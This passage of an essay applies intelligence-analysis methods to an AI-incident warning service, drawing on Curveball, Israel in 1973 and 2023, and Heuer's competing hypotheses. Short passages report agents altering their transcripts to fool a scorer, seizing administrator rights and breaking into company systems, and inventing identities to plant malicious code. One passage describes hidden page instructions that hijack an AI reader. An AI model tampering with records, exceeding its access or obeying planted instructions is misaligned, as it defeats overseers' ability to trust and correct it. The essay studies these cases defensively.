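Both contain the factor p × (1 − p), so the records accumulate in the ratio of λ_A to λ_B, which is the ratio of the true rates. The service can keep every record for analysis and use the thinned list only to choose searches. It could also divide each developer's full count by that developer's share of the searches, since 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both equal 100. Either way, it needs to log all its searches, including those that found nothing. The estimate for B will also be less certain, because it rests on ten incidents.

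Reports that arrive regardless of where the service is looking, such as legally required ones, weaken the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues found that they do not remove it, even when they carry as much weight as the incidents that police discover themselves. The correction should apply only to incidents that the searchers discovered. It also assumes that a search is equally good at revealing incidents at either developer, so a company that deletes its logs will still look safe.

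### The same loop inside one AI agent

An AI agent can complete in seconds the kind of loop that took the KGB weeks. Suppose a user asks, "Is Developer A hiding safety incidents?" The question suggests a hypothesis, so the agent's first query might be "Developer A safety incident cover-up". The search engine returns pages that match those words, perhaps a lawsuit, a critic's blog and an interview with a former employee. These fill the agent's context, the text the model can take into account at once. When the context gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary, such as "several sources question A's transparency". The summary leaves out a page showing that A disclosed one incident within two days. The agent's next query is "Developer A whistleblower". It never looks up Developer B, so it doesn't find out that B has just as many critics.

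Ensign's correction is hard to apply here because nobody knows how likely the agent was to search for something else. Experiments have begun to show where the bias enters the process.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) builds on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. People see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. Many guess "numbers rising by two", try 8, 10, 12, and become more certain with every yes. The real rule is any three rising numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it also gets a yes. Most earlier studies of confirmation bias in language models gave the model a claim and checked whether it favoured the supporting arguments. *Failing to Falsify* examines which tests a model chooses while it is still exploring, and locates the bias in that choice. This bias matters more for an agent than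 for a chatbot, because the agent gathers its own evidence.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tracks confirmation bias through a whole search by comparing agents that received a wrong hypothesis from the user with agents that received none. The agents wrote their own queries and chose which results to open. The researchers had labelled each document's role without telling the agents, so they could trace where the searches diverged. In one example, both agents opened evidence against the wrong hypothesis but still gave different answers, so getting an agent to open a contrary source is not enough to prevent the bias.

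The same experiments found that the order of the initial evidence affected the final answer more when agents had to search for documents and open them. When the researchers supplied all the evidence in full at the start, they could barely detect an effect of order. This suggests a simple safeguard of giving everything the agent collected to a fresh model that has not seen the search. The fresh model would still lack any documents that the agent never collected. The experiments also used tidy tasks with known answers, whereas on the open web nobody has labelled the counter-evidence, and some of it was never written down.

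### What the remedies cost

A service could reserve a fixed share of its searches, say 10%, for targets chosen at random. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who visited districts entirely at random would learn their true crime rates. It is better to keep the random finds separate and estimate the rates from them alone than to mix them into the main file. If the mixed file directs the other 90% of searches, and the true rates are 10% in area A and 11% in area B, B will eventually account for about 70% of the records instead of the 52% that its rate warrants.

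The drawback of random searches is that most find nothing. If one page in 1,000 describes an incident, 100 random pages will include no incidents about 90% of the time. So it makes more sense to pick developers, months or types of source at random than individual pages. Searches made for someone else's purposes can have a similar benefit, as Anthropic's gathering of transcripts for METR did.

Another option is to keep the hypothesis from the collector. Moscow told its officers what it feared. It could instead have asked them to count the lit windows at several ministries every week for a year, without explaining why, and it would at least have learned what was normal. Similarly, instead of asking a collector to "find evidence that developer A is hiding incidents", an analyst could ask for "every incident that these eight developers disclosed in June, with the date it happened and the date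 they disclosed it". Blind collectors are worse at improvising, though, because someone who knows the purpose may recognise an important document that nobody thought to request.

Blinding is much easier with AI agents than with people. A service can start a new agent that has never seen the hypothesis, which the KGB could not do with its London station. It can also run an informed agent alongside and compare their findings. The wording of the request may still give the hypothesis away, and both agents may have absorbed the same popular beliefs in training.

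Analysts can also ask what they would expect to see if their hypothesis were false. Suppose a developer stops publishing test results, and an analyst suspects that it is hiding a dangerous capability. If the real reason is that the testing team has left, professional networking sites should show the departures, there should be new job adverts, and results for harmless abilities should have stopped too. An AI agent can look for all of this in a few minutes. Finding this evidence is less reassuring if the company is trying to deceive people, because it would deliberately leave signs of an innocent explanation. Checking for them also uses up searches that could have covered other dangers.

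The most systematic remedy is to choose each query by its expected value of information, meaning how much it should improve the decision. If L(a) is the loss from taking action a, the value of query q is

V(q) = min_a E[L(a)] − Σ_r P(r | q) × min_a E[L(a) | r] − c(q)

The first term is the expected loss from the best action available now. The sum is the expected loss if the decision-maker sees the result r before choosing, averaged over the possible results, and c(q) is the cost of the query.

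Take the earlier case in which halting all of a company's tests needlessly costs $2 million and a break-in costs $10 million, so that a halt is worthwhile above a probability of about 17%. Suppose the probability is now 10%. The best action is to let the tests run, with an expected loss of $1 million. An analyst could check the network logs for forbidden traffic, which would appear in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. If the traffic is there, the probability of danger rises to 47% and the company should halt. If not, it falls to 2.4% and the tests can continue. There is then a 9% chance of a needless halt and a 2% chance of a missed break-in, so the expected loss is

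9% × $2 million + 2% × $10 million = $380,000

The check is worth up to $620,000.

Suppose the analyst instead searches for articles by people worried about the company. Such articles exist in 90% of dangerous cases and 80% of harmless ones. Finding them raises the probability of danger from 10% to 11%, and finding none lowers it to 5%. The company should let the tests run either way, so the search is worth nothing, although an analyst who finds the articles may well feel that they confirm the suspicion. Much of what the London station sent to Moscow was probably evidence of this kind.

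The formula needs numbers that analysts often don't have. *Failing to Falsify* notes a similar limitation in earlier work that chose tests by expected information gain, which counts any reduction in uncertainty, whether or not it affects a decision. That method requires a full list of hypotheses and a probability for each. It can also undervalue a search that is useful only in combination with another. More seriously, the probabilities come from the person whose beliefs need checking. If that person is almost certain of an attack, hardly any single result would change the decision, so the formula gives almost every search a value of zero. The formula also assigns no searches to dangers that nobody has listed. A service that uses it should therefore still choose some of its searches at random, though the right share is a guess until somebody tests it.

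## Checking whether a report is true and independent

A good search may return ten documents that agree. Before treating them as ten pieces of evidence, an analyst needs to know who first made each claim, whether that person was in a position to know it, and whether the other documents add anything. American intelligence agencies failed to establish this before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although some of their officers distrusted the main source.

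### Curveball

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and the means to make more. According to the National Security Archive, the two main official investigations found that this claim rested mostly on information obtained indirectly from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* calls his story the centrepiece of the report from one of these investigations, the 2005 inquiry by a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

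Almost no American could question Curveball. A foreign intelligence service, later identified as Germany's, interviewed him and refused the Americans direct access, saying that he would not speak to them. It passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human sources, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Defense HUMINT regarded itself as a "conduit" and thought that analysts should check the source. But the analysts could check only whether the story was consistent and technically plausible. It was both, but Curveball was a chemical engineer and might well have been able to invent such a story.

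One American official did meet Curveball, in May 2000, to evaluate whether he had been exposed to a biological agent, but the result was inconclusive. The official noticed that Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had cited his lack of English as a reason for refusing meetings. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball's mobile laboratories supposedly used. Analysts discounted this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. They therefore did not count the wall as evidence against Curveball's account, even though a clear path would have supported it.

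Meanwhile the official wording became more confident. In December 2000 an intelligence report attributed the claim to a single source and said nobody could confirm it. In October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons, and credited the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Three other people had mentioned such laboratories, in one report each. One later retracted his story. Defense HUMINT had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but it never recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The Americans never learned who had supplied the third person's information.

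The doubts about Curveball were passed on less effectively than his claims. Around the time of the estimate, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign service had lunch with the service's representative. By the division chief's account, the representative said that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if asked. The chief passed the remark on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence and did not know how much depended on Curveball.

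One of his officers argued the point with a CIA weapons analyst at a heated meeting that December. The officer said that the supposed corroboration proved only that Curveball had visited certain places, and that Curveball had become less helpful once he had secured residence. The analyst answered that Curveball's information was detailed, accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting relied on the analyst, and his written summary played down the objections. Accounts differ on how much the CIA's leaders heard after that. The commission found no evidence that they told Powell about the objections, and noted that the criticism became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy.

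After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. They concluded that he had made the story up, probably to win asylum.

### How the uncertainty disappeared

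Curveball's reports on biological weapons also influenced judgments about chemical weapons, which he knew nothing about. A chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had begun to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports pushed them back towards their earlier view, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The analysts also saw more trucks in satellite images of ammunition depots and took this as a sign that weapons production had risen. They did not know how much the United States had increased its satellite coverage of such sites, and much of the apparent rise in truck traffic may have come from taking more pictures. The same collection bias makes AI incidents seem to multiply when companies start searching their logs.

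The commission calls this building of one judgment on another "layering". Suppose analysts think it 70% likely that a source is honest, 90% likely that Iraq is making biological weapons if he is, and 80% likely that it is making chemical weapons if it is making biological ones. The probability that the whole chain holds is

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 50%

If each author treats the previous paper's conclusion as settled, the last paper will report 80%. This can happen without anyone exaggerating, because leaving out the previous paper's doubts is enough.

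Better checking of Curveball might not have led anyone to the truth. The commission put most of the blame on a strong assumption that Iraq still had its weapons. Several human sources said before the war that it did not, and intelligence officers tended to dismiss their reports as disinformation. But without Curveball the agencies would have had much less reason to be confident. The commission, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times, thought having no human sources would have been better than "being seduced by a human source who is telling lies".

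### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have a system for recording such doubts, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses in a version of its own. It uses a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility, and the two are meant to be judged independently. A trusted informant with an unlikely story might get A5, while a habitual liar whose story others have confirmed might get E1.

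In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains how likely a report was to be true if it carried only one of these grades. The table gives their average answers.

| Source reliability | Chance that the report is true | Information credibility | Chance that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
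| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtful | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: cannot be judged | not asked | 6: cannot be judged | not asked |

The averages look sensible, but individual captains disagreed widely. One took "not usually reliable" to mean a 15% chance that the report was true, and another took it to mean 70%. Individual captains were fairly consistent when they repeated the exercise two weeks later, so the problem was mainly communication between people. Only about a quarter of them treated the two scales as independent. In an earlier army field exercise that Samet cites, 87% of the grades were matching pairs such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2, so the grades did little to separate good reports from bad ones.

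Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested the system on 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public, and the two groups responded in much the same way. When the two grades conflicted, the analysts thought an E1 report slightly more likely to be accurate than an A5 report, but called the A5 report more trustworthy. An earlier study had suggested that people judge less consistently when the grades conflict. Kelly and colleagues found that this result depended on how the researchers scored consistency, and they left the question open.

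The credibility grade partly measures agreement with what the service already believes, and better training wouldn't fix this because the problem is in the definitions. Under an older NATO standard, information could earn a 5 for contradicting previous reports and a 1 for matching existing information from a different source. A surprising claim does need more evidence, but under this standard an Iraqi who truthfully said in 2002 that the weapons were gone could have received a 5. Curveball's claims could have received a 1 from a grader who took his three supporters at face value.

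Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single probability that the report is true. That would remove the ambiguous wording but still mix the new evidence with prior belief. A likelihood ratio for the claim, as for any other indicator, would be more useful to a warning service. For example, an asylum seeker who gains from an alarming story might tell it whether or not it is true, so the ratio is close to 1 however plausible the story sounds.

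### Ten reports from one source

Circular reporting happens when one claim reaches analysts through several channels and they mistake it for several independent confirmations. The Silberman-Robb Commission thought circular reporting helped to explain why Western intelligence services seemed to agree about Iraq. The services had shared their reports widely without identifying the sources, so each could find its own information in another's files and take it as confirmation.

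Sources can also be partly dependent, as when two journalists talk to different people who attended the same briefing. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n sources each estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is r. The error of their average then has variance

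σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent sources would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten reports with r = 0.6, this is 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

| Correlation between errors | 3 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
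| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the errors in a set of reports have an average correlation of r, the reports are worth at most 1/r independent ones, however many arrive. At a correlation of 0.6, going from ten reports to a hundred adds almost nothing. AI models can share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges.

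An analyst who overcounts independent sources could report near certainty about an event that probably did not happen. Suppose the event has a prior probability of 1%, and each report is four times as likely to appear if the event happened as if it didn't. One report raises the probability to about 4%, and ten independent reports would raise it above 99.9%. But if the ten are worth only 1.6 independent reports, a rough calculation that raises 4 to the power of 1.6 gives about 8%.

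The r in the formula is the correlation between the sources' errors. Honest witnesses to a real event will agree because they saw the same thing, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are dependent. An analyst also can't measure r from a single event. Estimating it requires a record of past mistakes or an investigation of where each report came from. The formula also assumes that all the sources are equally reliable and equally related, which wasn't true of Curveball and his three supporters. In practice, it is mainly useful for showing how much a guess about independence matters.

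### Copies, summaries and planted text

Suppose an engineer posts that an agent at Developer A copied itself to an outside server. Six news sites report the post, two automated services summarise the news stories, and an incident database adds an entry based on one of the summaries. An AI collector finds ten pages, but the engineer is the only source for all ten. If one of the news sites also obtained the server logs, its story contains new evidence and should count separately.

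Each rewrite can also remove some of the doubt in the original report. "An engineer says an agent may have copied itself" becomes "an agent reportedly copied itself", and then "after the escape at Developer A". This is the same layering that took the Iraq analysts two years, but a program can do it in an hour. The KGB's London station did something similar by hand when it turned a British newspaper story into a top-priority cable.

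An AI agent can open all ten pages, follow their links and find the earliest date within minutes. Matching the wording will catch direct copies but miss paraphrases, which language models produce easily, so it's better to compare unusual details, especially mistakes. If five stories give the same wrong date for the incident, they probably share an origin. The service also needs to check whether a report repeats its own claims. If a news site quotes its weekly brief, the collector may pick up that story the following week, and it could look like independent confirmation.

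Some copies may be meant to mislead. A company, a rival or a government that wants AI systems to repeat a claim can publish it on many pages under different names, and language models have made such pages easy to produce. In the British tests described earlier, an agent invented online identities while trying to get malicious code into a software project, so an AI agent may have invented all the people who appear to support a claim. The number of pages repeating a claim is therefore weak evidence that it is true. A court filing, or a log kept by the victim of an intrusion, is harder to fake and has a known custodian.

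A page can also contain instructions meant for the AI system that reads it, sometimes placed where a human visitor won't see them. The instructions might be to describe the company as safe or to ignore a rival source. This can work because a language model receives both its user's request and the page as text and may fail to tell them apart. One precaution is to let the agent that opens pages only return quotations, dates and links. An ordinary program can check that each quotation appears on the page, and a separate agent can then judge the evidence. This limits what the first agent can do if it is hijacked, although it could still choose misleading quotations. If someone finds hidden instructions, the service should keep the page and record the instructions, since they are evidence about whoever put them there.

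### Records altered by the agents under investigation

Investigators of AI incidents usually treat an agent's transcript, the record of its reasoning and actions, as the best evidence. The Hugging Face case showed that agents can tamper with this evidence. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of them. Where the agents gave a reason, they were again targeting the automatic scorer, not human investigators.

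Every alteration the investigators found was a small experiment, obvious to anyone who read it. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out. The 7% is therefore a minimum, because it would not include a successful forgery.

A second record kept somewhere else makes forgery harder, because an agent would have to change both consistently. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had sent them. They did this to see how complete the transcripts were, but the same comparison can expose an altered record. The agents could write to the message board and had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it, so the two records were not fully independent. Hugging Face's own logs were a better check on what the agents had done there, although the agents had broken into that company's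 systems too.

AI reviewers aren't always as suspicious of such records as they need to be. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that did most of their reading, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Similarly, in Anthropic's 2026 tests, a monitor accepted a model's mistaken claim to be in a simulation. Both models trusted a source's account of itself too much, as the Iraq analysts had done with Curveball.

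Neither case gives an error rate for judging ordinary web pages. A warning service could measure one for its own collector by showing it an invented claim on one page, then on ten pages that plainly copy the first, and asking each time how likely the claim is to be true. The two estimates should be almost the same. A second test could keep the text fixed and change only the source, from an eyewitness to someone with no access, to see whether the estimate falls.

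### A record of where each claim came from

An AI collector should save a provenance record with every claim so that an analyst can check where the claim came from without repeating the search. The table shows what the record might contain for Curveball and for the *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about gaps in monitoring before the Hugging Face breach.

| Field | Curveball's mobile laboratories | The warning inside OpenAI |
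|---|---|---|
| Original source | One Iraqi engineer | Two unnamed employees |
| Date | Events from 1995 onwards, reported from 2000 | Emails sent before the breach, reported after it |
| Access | Claimed to have worked on the programme; unverified | Worked at the company; exact roles unknown |
| Motive | Wanted asylum | Unknown; perhaps concern about safety, perhaps a dispute with managers |
| Path | Foreign service, Defense HUMINT, analysts, joint estimate, Powell's speech | Emails, newspaper, commentary by Gary Marcus |

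The path reveals circular reporting. If two claims go back to the same person or document, the service should count them once, plus anything someone later in the path added from their own knowledge. Someone who collected both the newspaper report and Marcus's commentary would have two documents about one pair of employees. The date field needs both the date of the event and the date of publication, as in Grabo's chronologies.

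Protecting sources makes such records harder to share. Readers of CIA reports usually could not tell whether a series came from one person or several, partly because the agency wanted to keep its sources secret. An AI warning service that hears from company insiders also needs to protect its sources. It can give each source a permanent code and restrict access to the file that links codes to names. Readers could then see that eleven reports all came from source 14 without learning that person's identity. The code may still help reveal who the source is if only three people could have known everything in those reports.

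The record also needs to help analysts correct their judgments after they have used a claim. When Defense HUMINT identified the fabricator in May 2002, nothing attached the notice to his original report, so analysts had to remember it. Software can link each claim to every judgment that relies on it, and mark those judgments for review if the source withdraws the claim. The same links let an analyst see what evidence would remain without a particular source. In December 2002, the official who had called the meeting about Curveball understood that without Curveball, the case for biological weapons would rest on one other human source and "not much more", and the estimate that Powell's staff were reading should have included this.

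An AI collector can fill in all five fields in seconds, but if nobody knows a source's motive, it can easily make up a plausible one that later readers may mistake for a finding. The collector should have to quote the passage that supports each entry or write "unknown". If the source's access is unknown and an important decision depends on the claim, the next search should be for a firsthand witness.

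## Weighing rival explanations

An analyst can have accurate, independent reports and still draw the wrong conclusion. In autumn 1973, Israeli military intelligence knew in detail which forces Egypt and Syria had moved to their front lines. It judged an attack unlikely, but both countries attacked on 6 October.

### Israel in 1973

The judgment rested on two assumptions that Israelis later called "the conception": Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The first assumption came from excellent secret sources and had once been true. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for those weapons. Reports of this reached Israel, but the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, kept to the old assumption.

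His analysts found an innocent explanation for each piece of contrary evidence. They took the Egyptian build-up for an annual exercise. They attributed the Syrian build-up to fear of Israel, which had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft in September. When the Soviet Union suddenly flew its advisers' families out of both countries, the analysts wondered whether the Soviets had quarrelled with their allies. A lieutenant in Southern Command, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise was a cover for war, but his superior did not pass them on.

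Any one of these explanations could have been right, but the analysts needed all of them to be right in the same week. Suppose that each event had a one-in-three chance of happening in a week when no attack was planned, and was certain to happen if one was. If the events were otherwise unrelated, all three would occur together in only 1 in 27 such peaceful weeks. An analyst who began with a 2% probability of war should then have raised it to about 36%. These figures are invented, but they show how much analysts can underestimate a threat when they explain away each event separately.

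Israel had also planted listening devices on Egyptian communication lines. The chief of staff, David Elazar, believed they were switched on, and their silence reassured him. But Zeira had kept them off, apart from brief tests, because he feared the Egyptians would find them. The devices would have been silent whether or not war was coming, so their silence was not evidence either way. Early on 6 October a senior Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin that day. It began at about two in the afternoon, when Israel had barely started to call up its reserves.

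### Israel in 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies attacked from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Summaries of the Israeli military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, describe a settled belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm so that it could govern Gaza. Officers thought Hamas could cross the border at eight points at most, but it had prepared more than 60 routes.

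By 2022 Israeli military intelligence had a copy of Hamas's attack plan, but regarded it as an aspiration that Hamas couldn't carry out. In July 2023, according to the *New York Times*, an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. On the night before the attack, dozens of Hamas phones switched to Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers discussed this and other signs, but they had seen such activations before without an attack. They also trusted the border barrier's cameras, sensors and remotely controlled guns to give them time to respond, but Hamas disabled much of that equipment in the first minutes of the attack.

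The errors of 2023 were different from those of 1973, though people often describe 2023 as a repeat. In 1973 Israeli analysts knew what the Egyptian army could do but misjudged what Sadat intended, whereas in 2023 they misjudged both Hamas's abilities and its intentions. The conception of 1973 was a specific rule about weapons, which analysts could have checked against newer reports from the same sources. "Hamas is deterred" was much harder to test, since every quiet month seemed to confirm it and Hamas was deliberately staying quiet. The 2023 attack also needed less visible preparation. Egypt and Syria had to move whole armies, whereas a few thousand men who already lived near the border could assemble overnight. The sensors on the Gaza border were working, unlike the devices in Egypt, but they were good at detecting people only once they reached the fence, which was too late to prepare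 for an attack of that size.

### Heuer's matrix

In both cases the analysts asked whether the new evidence could fit what they already believed, and it nearly always could. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles originally written for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) proposed asking instead how well each piece of evidence fits every available explanation. He called this procedure the analysis of competing hypotheses.

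The analyst lists the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, then works along each row, rating how consistent that piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. In one common version, the ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes rows that do not help distinguish the hypotheses and adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, the analyst checks whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items, reports on all the hypotheses, and lists future events that would change the conclusion.

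Suppose an AI developer suddenly halts a large training run. The table gives invented ratings for four possible causes. The numbers in brackets are the probabilities of seeing each item of evidence if that cause were the real one.

| Evidence | Safety incident | Hardware fault | Commercial decision | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company says the pause is "technical" | +1 (80%) | +1 (80%) | +1 (80%) | +1 (80%) |
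| The data centre still draws its usual power | 0 (50%) | −1 (10%) | +1 (80%) | 0 (50%) |
| All staff must replace their passwords that day | 0 (40%) | −2 (2%) | −2 (2%) | +2 (90%) |
| The company calls in an outside safety evaluator | +1 (50%) | −1 (5%) | −1 (5%) | −1 (10%) |
| Sum of negative ratings | 0 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The company's statement is equally likely under all four hypotheses, so it gives no reason to favor one over another. An analyst who already suspected theft might read the vague wording as a cover-up and grow more confident. The matrix makes that mistake harder to make, because the analyst has to write +1 in the other three columns as well.

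Now compare the method's ranking with a calculation by Bayes' rule. Suppose that in similar past cases the cause was a hardware fault 60% of the time, a commercial decision 28%, a safety incident 10% and theft 2%. After the first three rows, the method has safety incident and theft tied at zero. Multiplying each base rate by the probabilities in its column, and rescaling the results so that they sum to 100%, gives 58% for a safety incident and 26% for theft. Theft fits the new passwords better, but it was much rarer to begin with. The fourth row breaks the tie, and a safety incident rises to about 89%. (This treats the rows as independent once the cause is known, which is doubtful for the passwords and the evaluator.)

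The method ignores base rates and discards supporting evidence, and its coarse scale can also change the answer. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three items count somewhat more strongly against B, but they differ on when to use a rating of −2. All three give A a total of −5. The first analyst rates each of B's items −2, for a total of −6, and prefers A. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, which produces a tie. The third reserves −2 for extreme cases, gives B a total of −3, and prefers B.

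A matrix also cannot select an explanation that nobody listed, such as the possibility that a government secretly ordered the halt. The explanations in its columns are supposed to be mutually exclusive, but an AI model that copied its own files to an outside server would fit under both "safety incident" and "theft".

The method probably would not have prevented Israel's intelligence failure in 1973. Analysts who trusted the conception would have entered "Egypt lacks long-range aircraft" as a row and marked it −2 under "attack". They would have removed the rows for troop movements, which fitted an exercise as well as an attack. The later step, checking which items the conclusion depends on, might have helped more. It would have drawn attention to the age of the reports behind the conception, and perhaps to the silent listening devices.

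### How the method has performed in tests

Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls the procedure "surprisingly effective" and "proven". Intelligence agencies widely adopted it after the failures of 2001 and 2003, but few people had tested it.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most informative test of Heuer's method. Fifty British analysts, with 14 months' experience on average, had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were told the size of each tribe, twelve facts about the man, and how common each fact was in each tribe. Half the analysts, chosen at random, first had half a day's training in the method and had to use it. The other half worked however they liked.

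The correct answer was a tribe with a 46% probability. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose it (36%), as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have scored 25%. Only 3 trained analysts used the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 untrained ones, as one would expect from a method with no place for base rates. The method also requires analysts to rely solely on inconsistent evidence, but only 5 of the 25 trained analysts did so, and 9 of the 25 reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix.

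The same analysts then filled in a questionnaire giving a probability for each tribe. Their four answers should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the trained group. The trained analysts' probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the untrained analysts' by 21, while random numbers would have been off by 33 points. The sample was so small that the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Trained analysts were much better at telling which of the twelve facts were useful, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

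Other tests are no more encouraging. Researchers tried the version of the method taught by Britain's Cabinet Office on a scenario adapted from the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. It made no statistically significant difference to how many people showed confirmation bias or were swayed by the order of the evidence. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2023) gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, and the method did not make their probability judgments more coherent. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) found that the method reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis. The experienced participants had shown less bias to start with.

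Defenders of the method have several replies, including an earlier experiment with the opposite result. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) highlighted a 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared the method with less formal approaches and found that it had a significant advantage.

They can also object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That answer is only partly convincing, because the experiment gave everyone the full list of hypotheses. The method may be most valuable for making analysts think of hypotheses they would otherwise overlook, and in 1973 and 2023 the hard part was taking the second hypothesis seriously.

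Another reply is that analysts who skip steps are not testing the method. This is fair to Heuer, but what an agency gains from paying for the training depends on how its analysts actually behave. Defenders also value the matrix because it shows colleagues what the analyst considered, but it is less useful as a record when more than a third of the conclusions don't follow from it.

On this evidence, a warning service should use the matrix to find facts that would separate the hypotheses, not to rank them by their totals. A manual from Britain's Ministry of Defence already moves in this direction by having analysts ask how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. That is the right question, but the analysts then add the scores instead of multiplying them, as Bayes' rule requires.

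### Averaging several analysts

Two simple calculations did much more to reduce the fifty analysts' errors than the training had. The first adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% total 120%, so 5 points would be subtracted from each. This adjustment cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. The second calculation averaged the adjusted answers of all fifty analysts, which cut the error to 9. Averaging the answers of just three analysts achieved most of that further reduction.

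Averaging many sets of random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so part of this improvement is less impressive than it looks. Averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, and the correct answers here were not extreme. However, averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the four tribes more accurate, which it could not do for random numbers. So the analysts had some knowledge that their individual mistakes had obscured.

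Evidence from real forecasts supports the same conclusion. US intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market, in which analysts bet on future events and could see the combined forecast. A published comparison found the market substantially more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions. Mandel (2019) favours averaging but was somewhat sceptical both that the market had outperformed conventional analysis and that any benefit came from combining many analysts' judgements.

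Averaging estimates removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. Averaging the estimates of ten Israeli analysts who all believed the conception would have produced the same mistaken estimate. Averaging works best when people write down their estimates before discussing them, and when some of those people come from outside the team.

### Devil's advocates

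After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence created a small review department, known as *Ipcha Mistabra* (Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary"), whose officers argue against the prevailing assessment. According to Israeli press reports, the department's head questioned whether Hamas was deterred in the weeks before the October 2023 attack. If the reports are right, the attack came as a surprise even though the department had challenged the prevailing assessment.

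This case fits Betts's worry that devil's advocacy turns into a ritual, though one case can't show that devil's advocates are useless, since nobody records the errors they prevent. A department that objects to every assessment will usually be wrong, which makes it less credible. If it objects less often, it will be more credible but may not object to the assessment that matters.

Siman-Tov in 1973 and the analyst in July 2023 both believed what they wrote and had specific evidence for it, but their superiors overruled or ignored them, so lack of dissent was not the main problem in either year. A devil's advocate might do more good by demanding a check than by arguing the other side. In 1973 the most useful question was whether the listening devices were on, and one honest answer would have settled it. For the halted training run, an advocate could ask which observation would count most strongly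 against the favoured explanation and whether anyone has looked for it.

### AI models as hypothesis writers

AI models can now do the first step of Heuer's method well. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 988 cases from sources such as accident investigations, IT failures and scientific papers. They removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose explanations worth investigating. Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. The comparisons included the explanations from the original expert documents, without identifying their source.

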